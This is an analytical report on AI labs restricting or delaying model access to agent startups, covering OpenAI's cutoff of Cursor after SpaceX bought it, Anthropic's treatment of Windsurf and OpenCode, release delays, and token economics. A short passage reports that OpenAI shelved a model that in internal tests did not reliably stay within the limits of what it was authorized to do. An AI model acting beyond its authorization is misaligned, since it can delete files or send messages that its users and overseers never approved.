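SpaceX absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab and the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. In April it announced a partnership with Cursor that gave it the right to buy the startup later in the year for $60 billion or pay $10 billion "for our work together", in the words of a post quoted by The American Bazaar (2026). In June, a few days after its own shares began trading, SpaceX chose to buy Cursor with stock. Fortune (2026) reported that the aim was a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code and Codex, and that the two companies had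 been training a model together for months. The purchase closed on 14 August.

OpenAI sent its notice two weeks later, on 28 August, using its right to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI's post explaining the decision praised Cursor's team and didn't accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. Its complaints were about the new owner. The post said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that the violation was distillation. OpenAI also said it had a new responsibility to make sure customers used Astra, which was about to be released, within its terms.

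The dispute with Twitter had also involved a cutoff. OpenAI had paid about $2 million a year for Twitter's full feed of posts, which it used in training, until Musk decided the price was too low and ended OpenAI's access, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

OpenAI's worry about distillation had some basis. Requests from Cursor's users pass through Cursor's servers, so Cursor's owner could collect many of OpenAI's outputs unless a contract or technical barrier prevented it. The timing only partly fits this worry. OpenAI chose the longest notice the contract allowed, so SpaceX kept access to the existing models for 76 more days, and only future models were refused immediately. This would make sense if OpenAI thought that Astra was worth copying and the older models hardly were any more, or if it mainly wanted to keep its best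 model for its own customers. IDC's view was closer to the second explanation, as it argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex.

Within a day, Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less", and Michael Truell of Cursor said that the company was talking to OpenAI and that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of user traffic. Engadget reported this as 5 percent of customers, but the two shares can differ. If one Cursor user in twenty relied on OpenAI's models for everything, Cursor risked losing 5 percent of its customers. If every user instead sent them one request in twenty, losing the models would have annoyed everyone slightly, and Cursor would probably have lost very few customers.

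Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would "continue to increase compute to support Claude models in Cursor" and was excited about working with the team at SpaceX. Claude already handled a large share of Cursor's usage, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*.

Press guides also told developers they could keep using OpenAI's models with a personal key or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. But the personal key didn't cover OpenAI's reasoning models, which people generally want for agent work.

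On 12 November, the day of the planned shutoff, OpenAI announced a temporary extension with no end date. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build and released a rewritten version. Truell, by then a senior vice-president at SpaceX's AI unit, said it was "continuing to double down" on choice of models, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Two days later OpenAI and SpaceX announced the agreement that replaced the cutoff.

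### Why did OpenAI change its mind?

Under the deal, Grok Build gets the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and OpenAI gets stronger protections over how SpaceX uses OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by both teams (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Neither company described the protections or disclosed the price.

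The rest is clearly labelled conjecture, most of it from TechCrunch. Clubic, a French technology site, relays three of TechCrunch's suggestions. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue from a popular coding tool before going public, and SpaceX may have preferred to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had just cost it $60 billion. SpaceX may also hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

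The suggested motives, OpenAI's revenue and SpaceX's investment, don't explain much by themselves, because both existed in August, when OpenAI gave notice anyway. Something must have changed between August and December. The companies say they agreed on safeguards against misuse, which would be a change and would address the objection OpenAI had raised, but this is also the explanation both would want the public to believe. A data-centre deal would also be a change, but nobody has confirmed one.

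The notice may have been partly a bargaining move. By cancelling, OpenAI could replace a contract written for an independent startup with one written for SpaceX. It had only a limited time to cancel, after which it would have had to supply a competitor on the old terms. The extension on the last day suggests that the two sides were close to an agreement by then and that OpenAI didn't want its models to disappear from Cursor in the meantime. OpenAI may equally have been serious about the cutoff in August and changed its mind once SpaceX offered better safeguards, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

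### The two cases side by side

| | Windsurf and Anthropic, 2025 | Cursor and OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reported sale to OpenAI, which fell through | Completed sale to SpaceX, the owner of xAI |
| Lab's stated reasons | Reluctance to sell Claude to OpenAI; scarce computing capacity | Distrust of Musk's companies; responsibility for the use of Astra |
| Notice | Less than five days | 76 days |
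| Existing models | Most direct capacity withdrawn | Never withdrawn |
| New model | Claude Sonnet 4, withheld for 55 days | Astra, withheld for about three months |
| Lab's share of the startup's use | Not published | About 5 percent of traffic, by Cursor's count |
| Substitutes | Claude through other providers, personal keys, Gemini, GPT-4.1, SWE-1 | Claude, Gemini, Grok, Cursor's own models, personal keys |
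| Duration | 43 days from Mohan's post to the return of direct access | 96 days from notice to new agreement |
| Result | Access restored under a new owner | New contract with added protections |

Neither lab moved to cut off a startup for releasing an agent first. Cursor's agent mode and Windsurf both came out about three months before Claude Code, and Anthropic kept supplying both companies after releasing it. OpenAI supplied Cursor for 16 months after releasing Codex. If competing with the lab's agent were enough to cause a cutoff, Anthropic should have refused Cursor, the larger competitor, long before it refused Windsurf.

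When Anthropic launched Claude 4 on 22 May 2025, Cursor and Devin got the new model that day, but Windsurf did not get direct access. Anthropic also made Claude Code generally available that day. Cursor and Devin competed with Claude Code too, so the timing is weak evidence that Anthropic denied Windsurf direct access to help its own product.

Anthropic's treatment of Cursor shows that a startup owned by a rival doesn't always get cut off. Kaplan had found it odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, yet a little over a year later Anthropic promised more Claude to Cursor, whose owner, SpaceX, trains competing models. One difference is that Anthropic needed SpaceX. A news report carried by Euronext (2026) mentioned an existing partnership between them, and if the figure of $1.25 billion a month is right, Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing power. Refusing Cursor would have meant a conflict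 with the company that houses part of Anthropic's operation. Cursor was also a very large buyer of Claude, and Anthropic may have considered xAI a weaker rival than OpenAI.

Cursor's experience is also a limited guide for other startups, because SpaceX owned Cursor when OpenAI gave notice. SpaceX was one of the most valuable companies in America, with its own models, a very large supercomputer and data-centre space that other labs wanted. OpenAI was negotiating with SpaceX, and an independent startup with a single model supplier would have had much less to offer. Windsurf, which was independent, got a few days' notice and regained access only when its ownership changed.

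### Did either cutoff slow agents down?

Neither dispute could have delayed the launch of a new kind of agent. Windsurf's agent had been on sale for over six months when Anthropic moved to cut off Windsurf, and Cursor's had been on sale for 21 months when OpenAI moved to cut off Cursor. Both agents continued to run on other models.

The cutoff limited what coding agents could do, but only for Windsurf's customers. For 55 days Windsurf couldn't include Claude Sonnet 4, one of the best coding models of the time, in its subscriptions, while three of its main competitors could. Developers who wanted an agent with that model could get one from Cursor, Cognition, Microsoft or Anthropic, usually the same day. The cutoff therefore moved some developers from one agent to another but did little to slow the improvement of coding agents overall. It would have mattered more if Anthropic had refused every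 startup at once, or if Windsurf had been the only company with a workable product.

Cursor's users had to wait about three months for Astra in the product. Most of the traffic went to other labs' models, so probably few users were much worse off, although developers with the hardest tasks may have minded.

Both labs had more influence over terms. After Anthropic's decision, Windsurf's free users could use Claude only if they opened an Anthropic account and paid Anthropic directly, and the July restoration didn't change this. OpenAI's notice ended with new restrictions on what SpaceX may do with the models' outputs. Founders also learned from the disputes that if they sell to one lab, they may lose access to the other labs' models. A buyer has to allow for that risk in its offer, and some founders may turn down a sale because of it.

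Two cases can't show how often labs move to cut off startups, and these two became public partly because the startups had something to gain from publicity. Mohan announced Windsurf's loss of access himself because users would have noticed within days. A startup that gives in to a warning, perhaps by dropping a feature or declining a buyer, has good reason to stay quiet because it still needs the lab, so the most effective threats would be the least likely to become public. There may also have been few such threats, since supplying startups is a large business for the labs.

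### Quieter cases

Several smaller restrictions also fit the pattern of Anthropic limiting access according to ownership. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI staff had used Claude Code in ways that broke the terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. In January 2026, months before SpaceX's deal with Cursor, xAI staff found that Claude had stopped responding when they used it in Cursor. In an internal memo obtained by the press, xAI co-founder Tony Wu attributed this to a new Anthropic policy towards major competitors. He expected xAI's productivity to suffer but thought the loss would push the company to build its own coding products. Anthropic could evidently block a rival's employees without cutting off Cursor itself, but it never gave Windsurf that option. Anthropic also objected to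 ByteDance's ownership of Trae, which lost access to Claude in late 2025.

Manus may be an exception. Anthropic doesn't appear to have cut off its access to Claude when Meta, which trains its own models, moved to buy it. But Manus hasn't said how much it still used Claude by then, and it may have been only a little.

What happened to OpenCode, an independent open-source coding agent, is closer to what startups fear, because no rival lab had bought it. Some of its users ran it on Anthropic's flat-rate subscriptions, which worked because OpenCode identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked this without warning. Anthropic said it objected to outside harnesses pretending to be its own, which broke its terms and made faults hard to trace. Its engineers also admitted that automatic filters had wrongly banned some accounts, and they reversed those bans.

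OpenCode's users could still use every Claude model if they paid by the token, so the agent was as capable as before. But Anthropic had, without notice, made OpenCode more expensive for heavy users than Claude Code running the same model. OpenAI, by contrast, let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode, so they could keep the agent at a flat price if they gave up Claude.

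## Do startups get the labs' best models later than the labs' own products do?

Startups usually get a lab's new model on the day the lab's own products get it, or within a month. OpenAI has reserved a few models for its own agents for longer, including the deep research model for 144 days. The labs' employees get every model before outsiders do, and Anthropic had its Mythos-class models for about four months before it put one on general sale.

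Delaying API access to a new model can matter more than cutting off one startup, because a delay affects every startup that relies on the lab. When Anthropic withheld Claude Sonnet 4 from Windsurf, it had to defend the decision in public, and developers could still get the model from Cursor. If a lab instead releases a model in its own agent before the API, users can't get it sooner by switching from one of these startups to another. The lab also doesn't have to defend singling out a customer, and it usually breaks no contract.

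Short delays add up if they recur. Suppose a lab releases a new model every T days and startups get each one D days late. If D is shorter than T, startups spend this share of their time on an outdated model:

share of time behind = D / T

If a lab releases a new model every 60 days and startups get it 15 days after the lab's own products do, startups are behind a quarter of the time. If the delay is 60 days or more, they are always behind, even though the lab never refuses anyone access. How much this hurts depends on how much better each model is than the last. A 15-day delay hardly matters if the new model solves one more task in a hundred, but a startup can lose customers if the new model does a job that the old one couldn't.

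### How long outside developers waited

The table uses the dates the labs announced where these are known. A negative number means that outside developers got the ability first.

| Model or feature | Lab's own product | API | Days from first use in the lab to own product | Days from own product to API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's computer use | 26 August 2025 | 22 October 2024 | Unknown | −308 |
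| Operator's model | 23 January 2025 | 11 March 2025, as a preview | Unknown | 47 |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 26 June 2025 | Unknown | 144 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 February 2025 | Unknown | 0 |
| codex-1 | 16 May 2025 | No release known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Unknown | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Unknown | 0 |
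| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | 23 September 2025 | Unknown | 8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 4 December 2025 | Unknown | 15 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | Unknown | 27 |
| Claude Mythos Preview and its successors | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 101 to 128 | Apparently 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | About 20 approved customers from 26 June 2026; general release unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
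| GPT-6 Astra | 4 September 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Unknown, but at least several weeks | 0 |

The long waits were for models that OpenAI had trained for a particular agent. Its general-purpose GPT-5 reached ChatGPT and the API on the same day. Anthropic let developers build on computer use ten months before it gave a small group of subscribers its own browser agent.

OpenAI's deep research agent, released on 2 February 2025, ran on an early version of o3, which outside developers couldn't buy until 16 April, 73 days later. The search startup Perplexity still released its own deep research tool on 14 February. By the companies' own figures, Perplexity's tool scored 21.1 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and OpenAI's scored 26.6 percent. The delay therefore didn't stop a startup from offering this kind of agent, but the startup's version was probably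 somewhat worse.

During the 47 days they waited for Operator's model, developers who wanted an agent that could control a screen had an even better alternative in Claude. Manus was using Claude when it launched five days before OpenAI's preview.

The Codex delays were shorter but came close together. Between the launch of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and the arrival of GPT-5.2-Codex in the API in January 2026, outside developers lacked the newest Codex model on 50 of 121 days, or 41 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates the harm, because OpenAI sold the general-purpose GPT-5.2 through the API from its first day and reported only a small advantage for the coding version. The delay grew with each of these three releases, but it did not grow again with Astra.

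OpenAI gave Astra to some cybersecurity customers on 3 September 2026, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Business and Pro customers began to get it a day later. IT之家's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra现已登陆ChatGPT Work、Codex及API* (2026) adds that OpenAI released Astra through the API and Codex at the same time, while subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan might have to wait several more days. If so, most startups got Astra before many of OpenAI's own customers did, though OpenAI had refused to give it to Cursor. However, Newsbricks' *GPT-6 Astra Delayed as Jensen Huang Declares AGI Has arrived* describes API developers as still waiting. It describes Pro subscribers the same way, so it probably reflects the situation before 4 September.

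For Mythos, the long wait was between Anthropic having the models and everyone else getting them. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and didn't make them generally available until June. In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Anthropic unveiled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, 101 to 128 days after it first had Mythos-class models, depending on when in February that was.

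Even then, startups didn't get quite what Anthropic's staff had. Anthropic gave general users Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version of Mythos. It had deliberately weakened Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, so a startup selling an agent that hunts for software flaws would notice the difference, though one selling a bookkeeping agent might not. OpenAI similarly limits Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted defenders, and it hasn't announced when most security startups will get them.

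### Why labs make developers wait

The labs most often cite safety as their reason for holding a model back. In February 2025 OpenAI said it was keeping the deep research model out of the API while it worked out how to assess the risk of AI changing people's beliefs. Amodei said Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models until stronger cyber safeguards were in place.

Who had to wait for a model is some evidence of whether safety was the real reason for the delay. A criminal can buy a ChatGPT or Claude subscription as easily as an API key, so a lab that fears misuse should normally hold a model back from its own subscribers too. Anthropic held Mythos back from its subscribers and lost sales by doing so, which makes its explanation more credible. OpenAI, however, sold deep research to its own subscribers and withheld it only from developers.

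OpenAI may still have had a safety reason to treat developers differently. A developer can use an API to send persuasive messages to thousands of people at once, and the lab sees less of what happens in a developer's product than in its own. But the delay also gave ChatGPT a feature that no startup could buy for nearly five months. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether safety or this advantage mattered more to OpenAI.

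Fear of distillation is another reason to restrict the API in particular, because an API makes it easy to collect a model's outputs in bulk. In *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, 龙 quotes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company warned that a distilled model could inherit dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. A former Anthropic researcher said that preventing distillation completely was basically impossible. Delaying API access might still be worthwhile for a lab, since nobody can copy a model they can't query, but it would only postpone the copying.

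Scarce computing capacity can also explain a delay. At launch, OpenAI described deep research as very compute-intensive and limited subscribers on the $200 plan to 100 queries a month. A lab short of capacity can earn more from a few hundred thousand expensive subscriptions than from an API that lets every developer send unlimited requests. It can also offer the model through the API and limit demand by charging a high price. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, IT之家 reported, eight times what OpenAI charged for GPT-5. A startup that sells flat-rate subscriptions may have access to such a model from the first day but be unable to afford to offer it to most of its users.

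Startups worry most that labs will delay access to their best models for commercial advantage, though no lab has given that as a reason for a delay. In August 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported on conversations with researchers at the labs and developers who build on their models. According to 龙's summary, developers were openly asking whether Anthropic and OpenAI would keep selling their best models to companies that competed with them. Some investors had warned developers that Anthropic might keep its most advanced technology for its own applications. The newest example of a customer in competition with its supplier was the design company Canva, because Anthropic had released a product that competed with Canva's core features.

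The Information also reported that the labs don't need to weaken a model when it powers their own applications. This could matter more than a delay of a few weeks. Suppose a lab sells a tool that scans a customer's code for flaws. The lab can run a full-strength model inside it because the lab controls how the tool uses the model. A startup selling the same product would have to use the weakened version, even if its customers were just as trustworthy. The lab would have a real safety reason for the restriction, but it would also gain a commercial advantage.

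The labs' public statements address only some of these fears. When OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol, it said it didn't want government approval of customers to become the "long-term default", and Anthropic promised to work with the government to expand access to Mythos. Amodei attributed the earlier wait to safeguards. These statements respond to the complaint that access is too narrow, but none is a promise that startups will get future models as early as the labs' own products do.

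Anthropic has a strong financial reason to keep selling its best models. Per-token sales made up 83 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Bloomberg figures cited by 龙 put total revenue at $4.73 billion in the first quarter and about $11.5 billion in the second, so per-token sales would have been about $13.5 billion over the six months. Only part of that came from agent startups. If Anthropic withheld its best models, customers would keep buying older ones for a while, but many of the largest have no long-term contract and could take their spending to a rival. The incentive to sell would weaken if Anthropic's own applications became more profitable than the API, which The Information's sources thought possible.

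### When the US government set the date

US export controls imposed on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic unveiled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, took both models offline. Startups and Anthropic's own products both lost access, so the controls gave Claude Code no advantage over its competitors.

Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Fable 5, the safer model that startups were waiting for, was still off, so the government had released the more powerful model first. The table's interval for Mythos-class models is therefore too short as a measure of lasting access. Startups didn't have that until some time after 26 June, at least 118 days after Anthropic first had such a model.

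Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, and found no risk that other public models didn't also present. Stamos is an executive at Corridor, an AI security company, so he may have had a commercial interest in access. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", which suggests officials thought there was something to fix.

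OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day, 26 June, but only to about 20 government-approved customers, which it did not name. It expected to offer the model more widely within weeks, and said that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold. In this case too, the lab's ordinary subscribers waited along with the startups. But an approved startup could have begun building with Sol before its competitors, and those left out couldn't get the model sooner by paying more or negotiating a better contract. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, without a law or a process.

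Government vetting may also become routine. An executive order from earlier that month created an officially voluntary framework under which officials can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. If every lab took part, startups and the labs' own subscribers would both get these models up to 30 days later. The labs' employees could presumably use the models during that time, so vetting would increase their head start over engineers at startups.

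The June order also showed that the harm from losing a model depends on preparation. Jan Karstens, the chief technology officer of Avantra, an automation company, told ITPro that teams that had planned for any model to disappear overnight "barely noticed", while everyone else "had to scramble". In a poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Zapier connects software from many suppliers, so it benefits from such worries, and the executives were describing what they expected rather than what they had experienced.

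### Labs that hold back their own models

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, so neither startups nor OpenAI's own subscribers got the model. In internal tests, it had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do. That fault would be especially serious in an agent, which can delete files or send messages rather than just suggest doing so. A startup that had built on the model might have had to answer to its customers for any damage, so OpenAI's decision may have protected startups as well as denied them a better model.

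Anthropic announced broader restraint on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that the industry must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He admits that a leading lab is in an awkward position, because its lead lets it set an example for others but also speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

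Anthropic took three steps that affect when models arrive.

| Step | What it delays | Who waits |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | Sale of models that Anthropic already has | Startups and Anthropic's own subscribers |
| Pretraining of the next model moved from November to January | The model itself, by at least six weeks | Everyone, including Anthropic's staff |
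| 14-day wait before using a new model in research on more capable ones | Anthropic's research | Anthropic's researchers |

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports the release pause and quotes Amodei as saying that such measures had caused "costly delays" in launching models both inside the company and commercially, so Anthropic's staff have also had to wait for some models. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

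Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins. Anthropic also kept releasing models while it campaigned for a slower pace, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. This is reassuring for startups, because they were still getting better models despite the restraint. The pretraining delay won't affect them until the next model would have been ready, and Anthropic could make up some of the time before then.

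Anthropic's new shareholders have little power to force an earlier release. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a special share that gives a company set up by Anthropic's co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance investors' interests against its stated public purpose. So a startup that runs on Claude can't assume that pressure for profit will always end a delay quickly.

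### Does a lab's restraint slow the agents built on its models?

A delay by one lab holds back the best available agents only until another lab catches up. The additional wait for an agent at a given level of ability is roughly:

additional wait = the shorter of (the lab's delay) and (its lead over the next lab)

Suppose a lab holds back a model for 120 days. If its closest rival is 90 days behind, users wait 90 more days, until startups can build the same agent on the rival's model. If the rival is ten days behind, they wait ten. If the rival was already ahead, the delay doesn't affect the best agents, but a startup that uses only the slower lab's models still waits the full 120 days.

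Amodei wrote in October that by holding back its Mythos-class models, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If Anthropic lost only part of its lead, no rival had fully caught up by June, and people waited nearly the full four months for agents based on a model this good. This rests on Amodei's own estimate of the lead, which he gave while defending the company against a critic. Most startups had no use for Mythos's best-known skill, finding flaws in software, so the delay may have hurt them less than it hurt security companies.

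The six-week delay in pretraining could have a similar effect or none. Amodei said that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic would have been six weeks ahead with its next model, agents at that level will arrive up to six weeks later. If OpenAI or Google would have reached that level first anyway, the delay will affect only startups that rely entirely on Claude.

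If a rule applied to every lab, startups could not avoid a delay by switching labs. Amodei proposes such rules for the United States. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a plan in which regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. The plan would also make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Smaller companies would be exempt, so agent startups would have no new legal duties, but they would get better models from American labs only as fast as the regulator allowed.

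A lab can also increase its advantage by delaying a model's release while using it internally. From February to June 2026, Anthropic's engineers could presumably use Mythos-class models to write code and test Claude Code, while engineers at Cursor and other startups used older ones. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. METR did not isolate the benefit of having the newest model before everybody else, which would be smaller than the total benefit of AI help, since startups also get faster with the models they can buy.

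Anthropic's 14-day rule reduces this advantage only slightly. If it had applied to the Mythos-class models in February, Anthropic could still have used them for research on their successors for 87 to 114 days before the June release. The rule covers work on more capable models, so it probably doesn't stop the Claude Code team from trying a new model in its harness on the first day.

For an agent startup, that testing time may matter more than the gap between a lab's product and the API. If a startup first sees a model on release day, then spends two weeks adapting its prompts and two more testing them, its agent will be four weeks behind a lab's agent that was ready at launch, even though the table would show an interval of zero. Labs shorten this delay for some startups by giving them early access. Anthropic's Claude 4 announcement included praise from Cursor and Replit, another coding startup,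 both of which had evidently tried the models before the public could. Early access is a favour, and a lab can stop offering it to a startup without suspending its account or giving notice.

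## Did the labs' own agents overtake the startups' because the labs own the models?

Anthropic's Claude Code passed Cursor, the best-selling coding agent from a startup, in revenue around the start of 2026. Owning the model probably helped, mainly because a token costs Anthropic much less than it costs a startup. But Cursor kept growing fast after Claude Code passed it, and xAI fell behind in coding even though it owned its models and a huge data centre. This comparison is limited to coding because public revenue figures for general-purpose agents are too sparse.

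### Who was ahead, and when

Most of the figures are run-rates, which companies usually calculate by multiplying their latest month's revenue by 12, according to the software developer Willison (2026). A run-rate of $1.2 billion therefore means that the product earned about $100 million in the latest month. A fast-growing product will have earned much less than its run-rate over the past year.

| Date | Claude Code | Cursor | Others |
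|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Not yet released | $65 million | GitHub Copilot, $400 million |
| June and July 2025 | Over $200 million (July) | $500 million (June) | Devin, $73 million (June); Windsurf, $82 million (July) |
| October and November 2025 | Nearly $1 billion (October) | $1 billion (November) | |
| December 2025 | Over $1 billion | $1.2 billion | |
| January and February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion (February) | $2 billion (February) | Codex, $1 billion (January) |
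| April 2026 | No figure | $3 billion | Cognition, including Windsurf, $492 million |
| June 2026 | No figure | $4 billion | |

Anthropic supplied most of the Claude Code figures. The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025) relays the July figure, vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025) relays the December figure, and Anthropic (2026) published the February figure in a funding announcement. The October figure comes from an unnamed source in a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025).

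For Cursor, The Decoder also reports the $500 million figure, and Artvoice's *Cursor Is Being Acquired By SpaceX For $60 Billion* (2026) reports the $1 billion figure. The 2026 figures are from Forbes' *Ovaj startup dosegnuo je četiri milijarde dolara godišnjeg prihoda* (2026), which got the June figure from a person familiar with the company. Cognition published Devin's figure. The rest come from Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (2026), written for Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

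In February, Anthropic said Claude Code's run-rate had more than doubled since the beginning of the year, to over $2.5 billion, so it probably began the year at about $1.25 billion or less. Cursor ended 2025 at $1.2 billion, so the two were roughly level at New Year. By mid-February, Claude Code was about $500 million ahead. These figures are consistent with Claude Code taking the lead in early 2026 or in late 2025, which is Asplund's date. Codex had not passed Cursor on these numbers, though in January it already earned about twice what Cognition earned in April.

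Claude Code's figure also depends on how much of each Claude subscription fee Anthropic assigns to it, because the subscription covers the chatbot too.

Anthropic's total revenue allows a rough estimate of Claude Code's revenue after February. Willison lists company-wide annual run-rates of $14 billion in February and $47 billion in May. If Claude Code kept its February share of about 18 percent, it was earning roughly $8 billion a year by May, twice Cursor's June figure. Artvoice also reports that Cursor's market share fell from 41 percent in June 2025 to 26 percent in May 2026, while Anthropic's reached about half. Artvoice doesn't name a source for these shares or say whether they measure revenue or users.

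Cursor thus lost much of its market share in a year when its revenue rose eightfold. Claude Code grew even faster and overtook it.

Usage figures are harder to compare because they measure different things. Cursor had more than a million daily users in April 2026, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026). Microsoft said in July 2025 that 20 million people had used GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, but that total includes everyone who ever tried it. *Anthropic Hits $30B ARR* (Moon, 2026), a personal blog post, attributes 4 percent of all commits (saved code changes) on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, to Claude Code. Those commits are unusually easy to count because Claude Code signs them by default.

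### What a month of agent work costs

A startup pays for tokens at the lab's list price, or at whatever discount it can negotiate, while the lab sells its own agent to individuals for a flat monthly fee. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose a developer's agent reads 50 million tokens in a month and writes 2 million:

50 × $4 + 2 × $20 = $200 + $40 = $240

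Caching lowers the bill a great deal. If 45 million of the input tokens come from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, the discount OpenAI gave on GPT-5, the same month costs:

5 × $4 + 45 × $0.40 + 2 × $20 = $78

This leaves out any fee for writing to the cache.

Anthropic's own cost is much lower. Tom's Hardware estimates from the prospectus that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers. If that average applies here, the month's work would cost Anthropic $36 to serve without caching and about $12 with it. Anthropic introduced its Max subscriptions in April 2025 at $100 and $200 a month, above the $20 Pro plan. The table shows what a startup and Anthropic would each have left if both charged those prices for the same work.

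| Monthly price | Startup, no caching | Anthropic, no caching | Startup, with caching | Anthropic, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$220 | −$16 | −$58 | $8 |
| $100 | −$140 | $64 | $22 | $88 |
| $200 | −$40 | $164 | $122 | $188 |

In the $20 row, which matters most, Anthropic makes a small profit with caching on a customer who costs the startup $58 a month. Better software would fix this for the startup only if it cut token use by about three-quarters, because most of the price the startup pays per token is Anthropic's margin.

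But when computing capacity is short, Anthropic's advantage is smaller than the table suggests. If Anthropic could have sold the same tokens to a startup for $78, serving them to a $20 subscriber cost it $58 in lost sales, the same amount the startup would have lost. On that view, Anthropic was giving up income to win users for Claude Code, much as startups spend investors' money on cheap subscriptions, though Anthropic could afford to do so for longer. It has a real cost advantage once it has spare capacity, because serving subscribers then doesn't displace other sales.

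The 85 cents is also flattering because it leaves out the cost of developing models, which Anthropic constantly has to replace. Models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80 percent of third-quarter revenue, according to the prospectus as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1* (OnlyCFO, 2026). If half of research and development spending counted as a cost of serving customers, the margin would be about 55 percent. OnlyCFO chose half arbitrarily, to show how sensitive the margin is to how that spending is counted.

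Subscribers don't get unlimited use either. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude Code and said that one subscriber had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. Flat pricing works only if light users' fees cover the cost of heavy users, and agents greatly increase how much heavy users consume.

### Who may use a Claude subscription

Outside agents also benefited from the cheap tokens while Anthropic let subscribers use their plans in them. Anthropic blocked this use in OpenCode in January 2026. fusion94 (2026), a developer's blog, describes another block on OpenCode and similar harnesses in March, which Anthropic justified by citing a shortage of capacity. On 4 April Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans in OpenClaw, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

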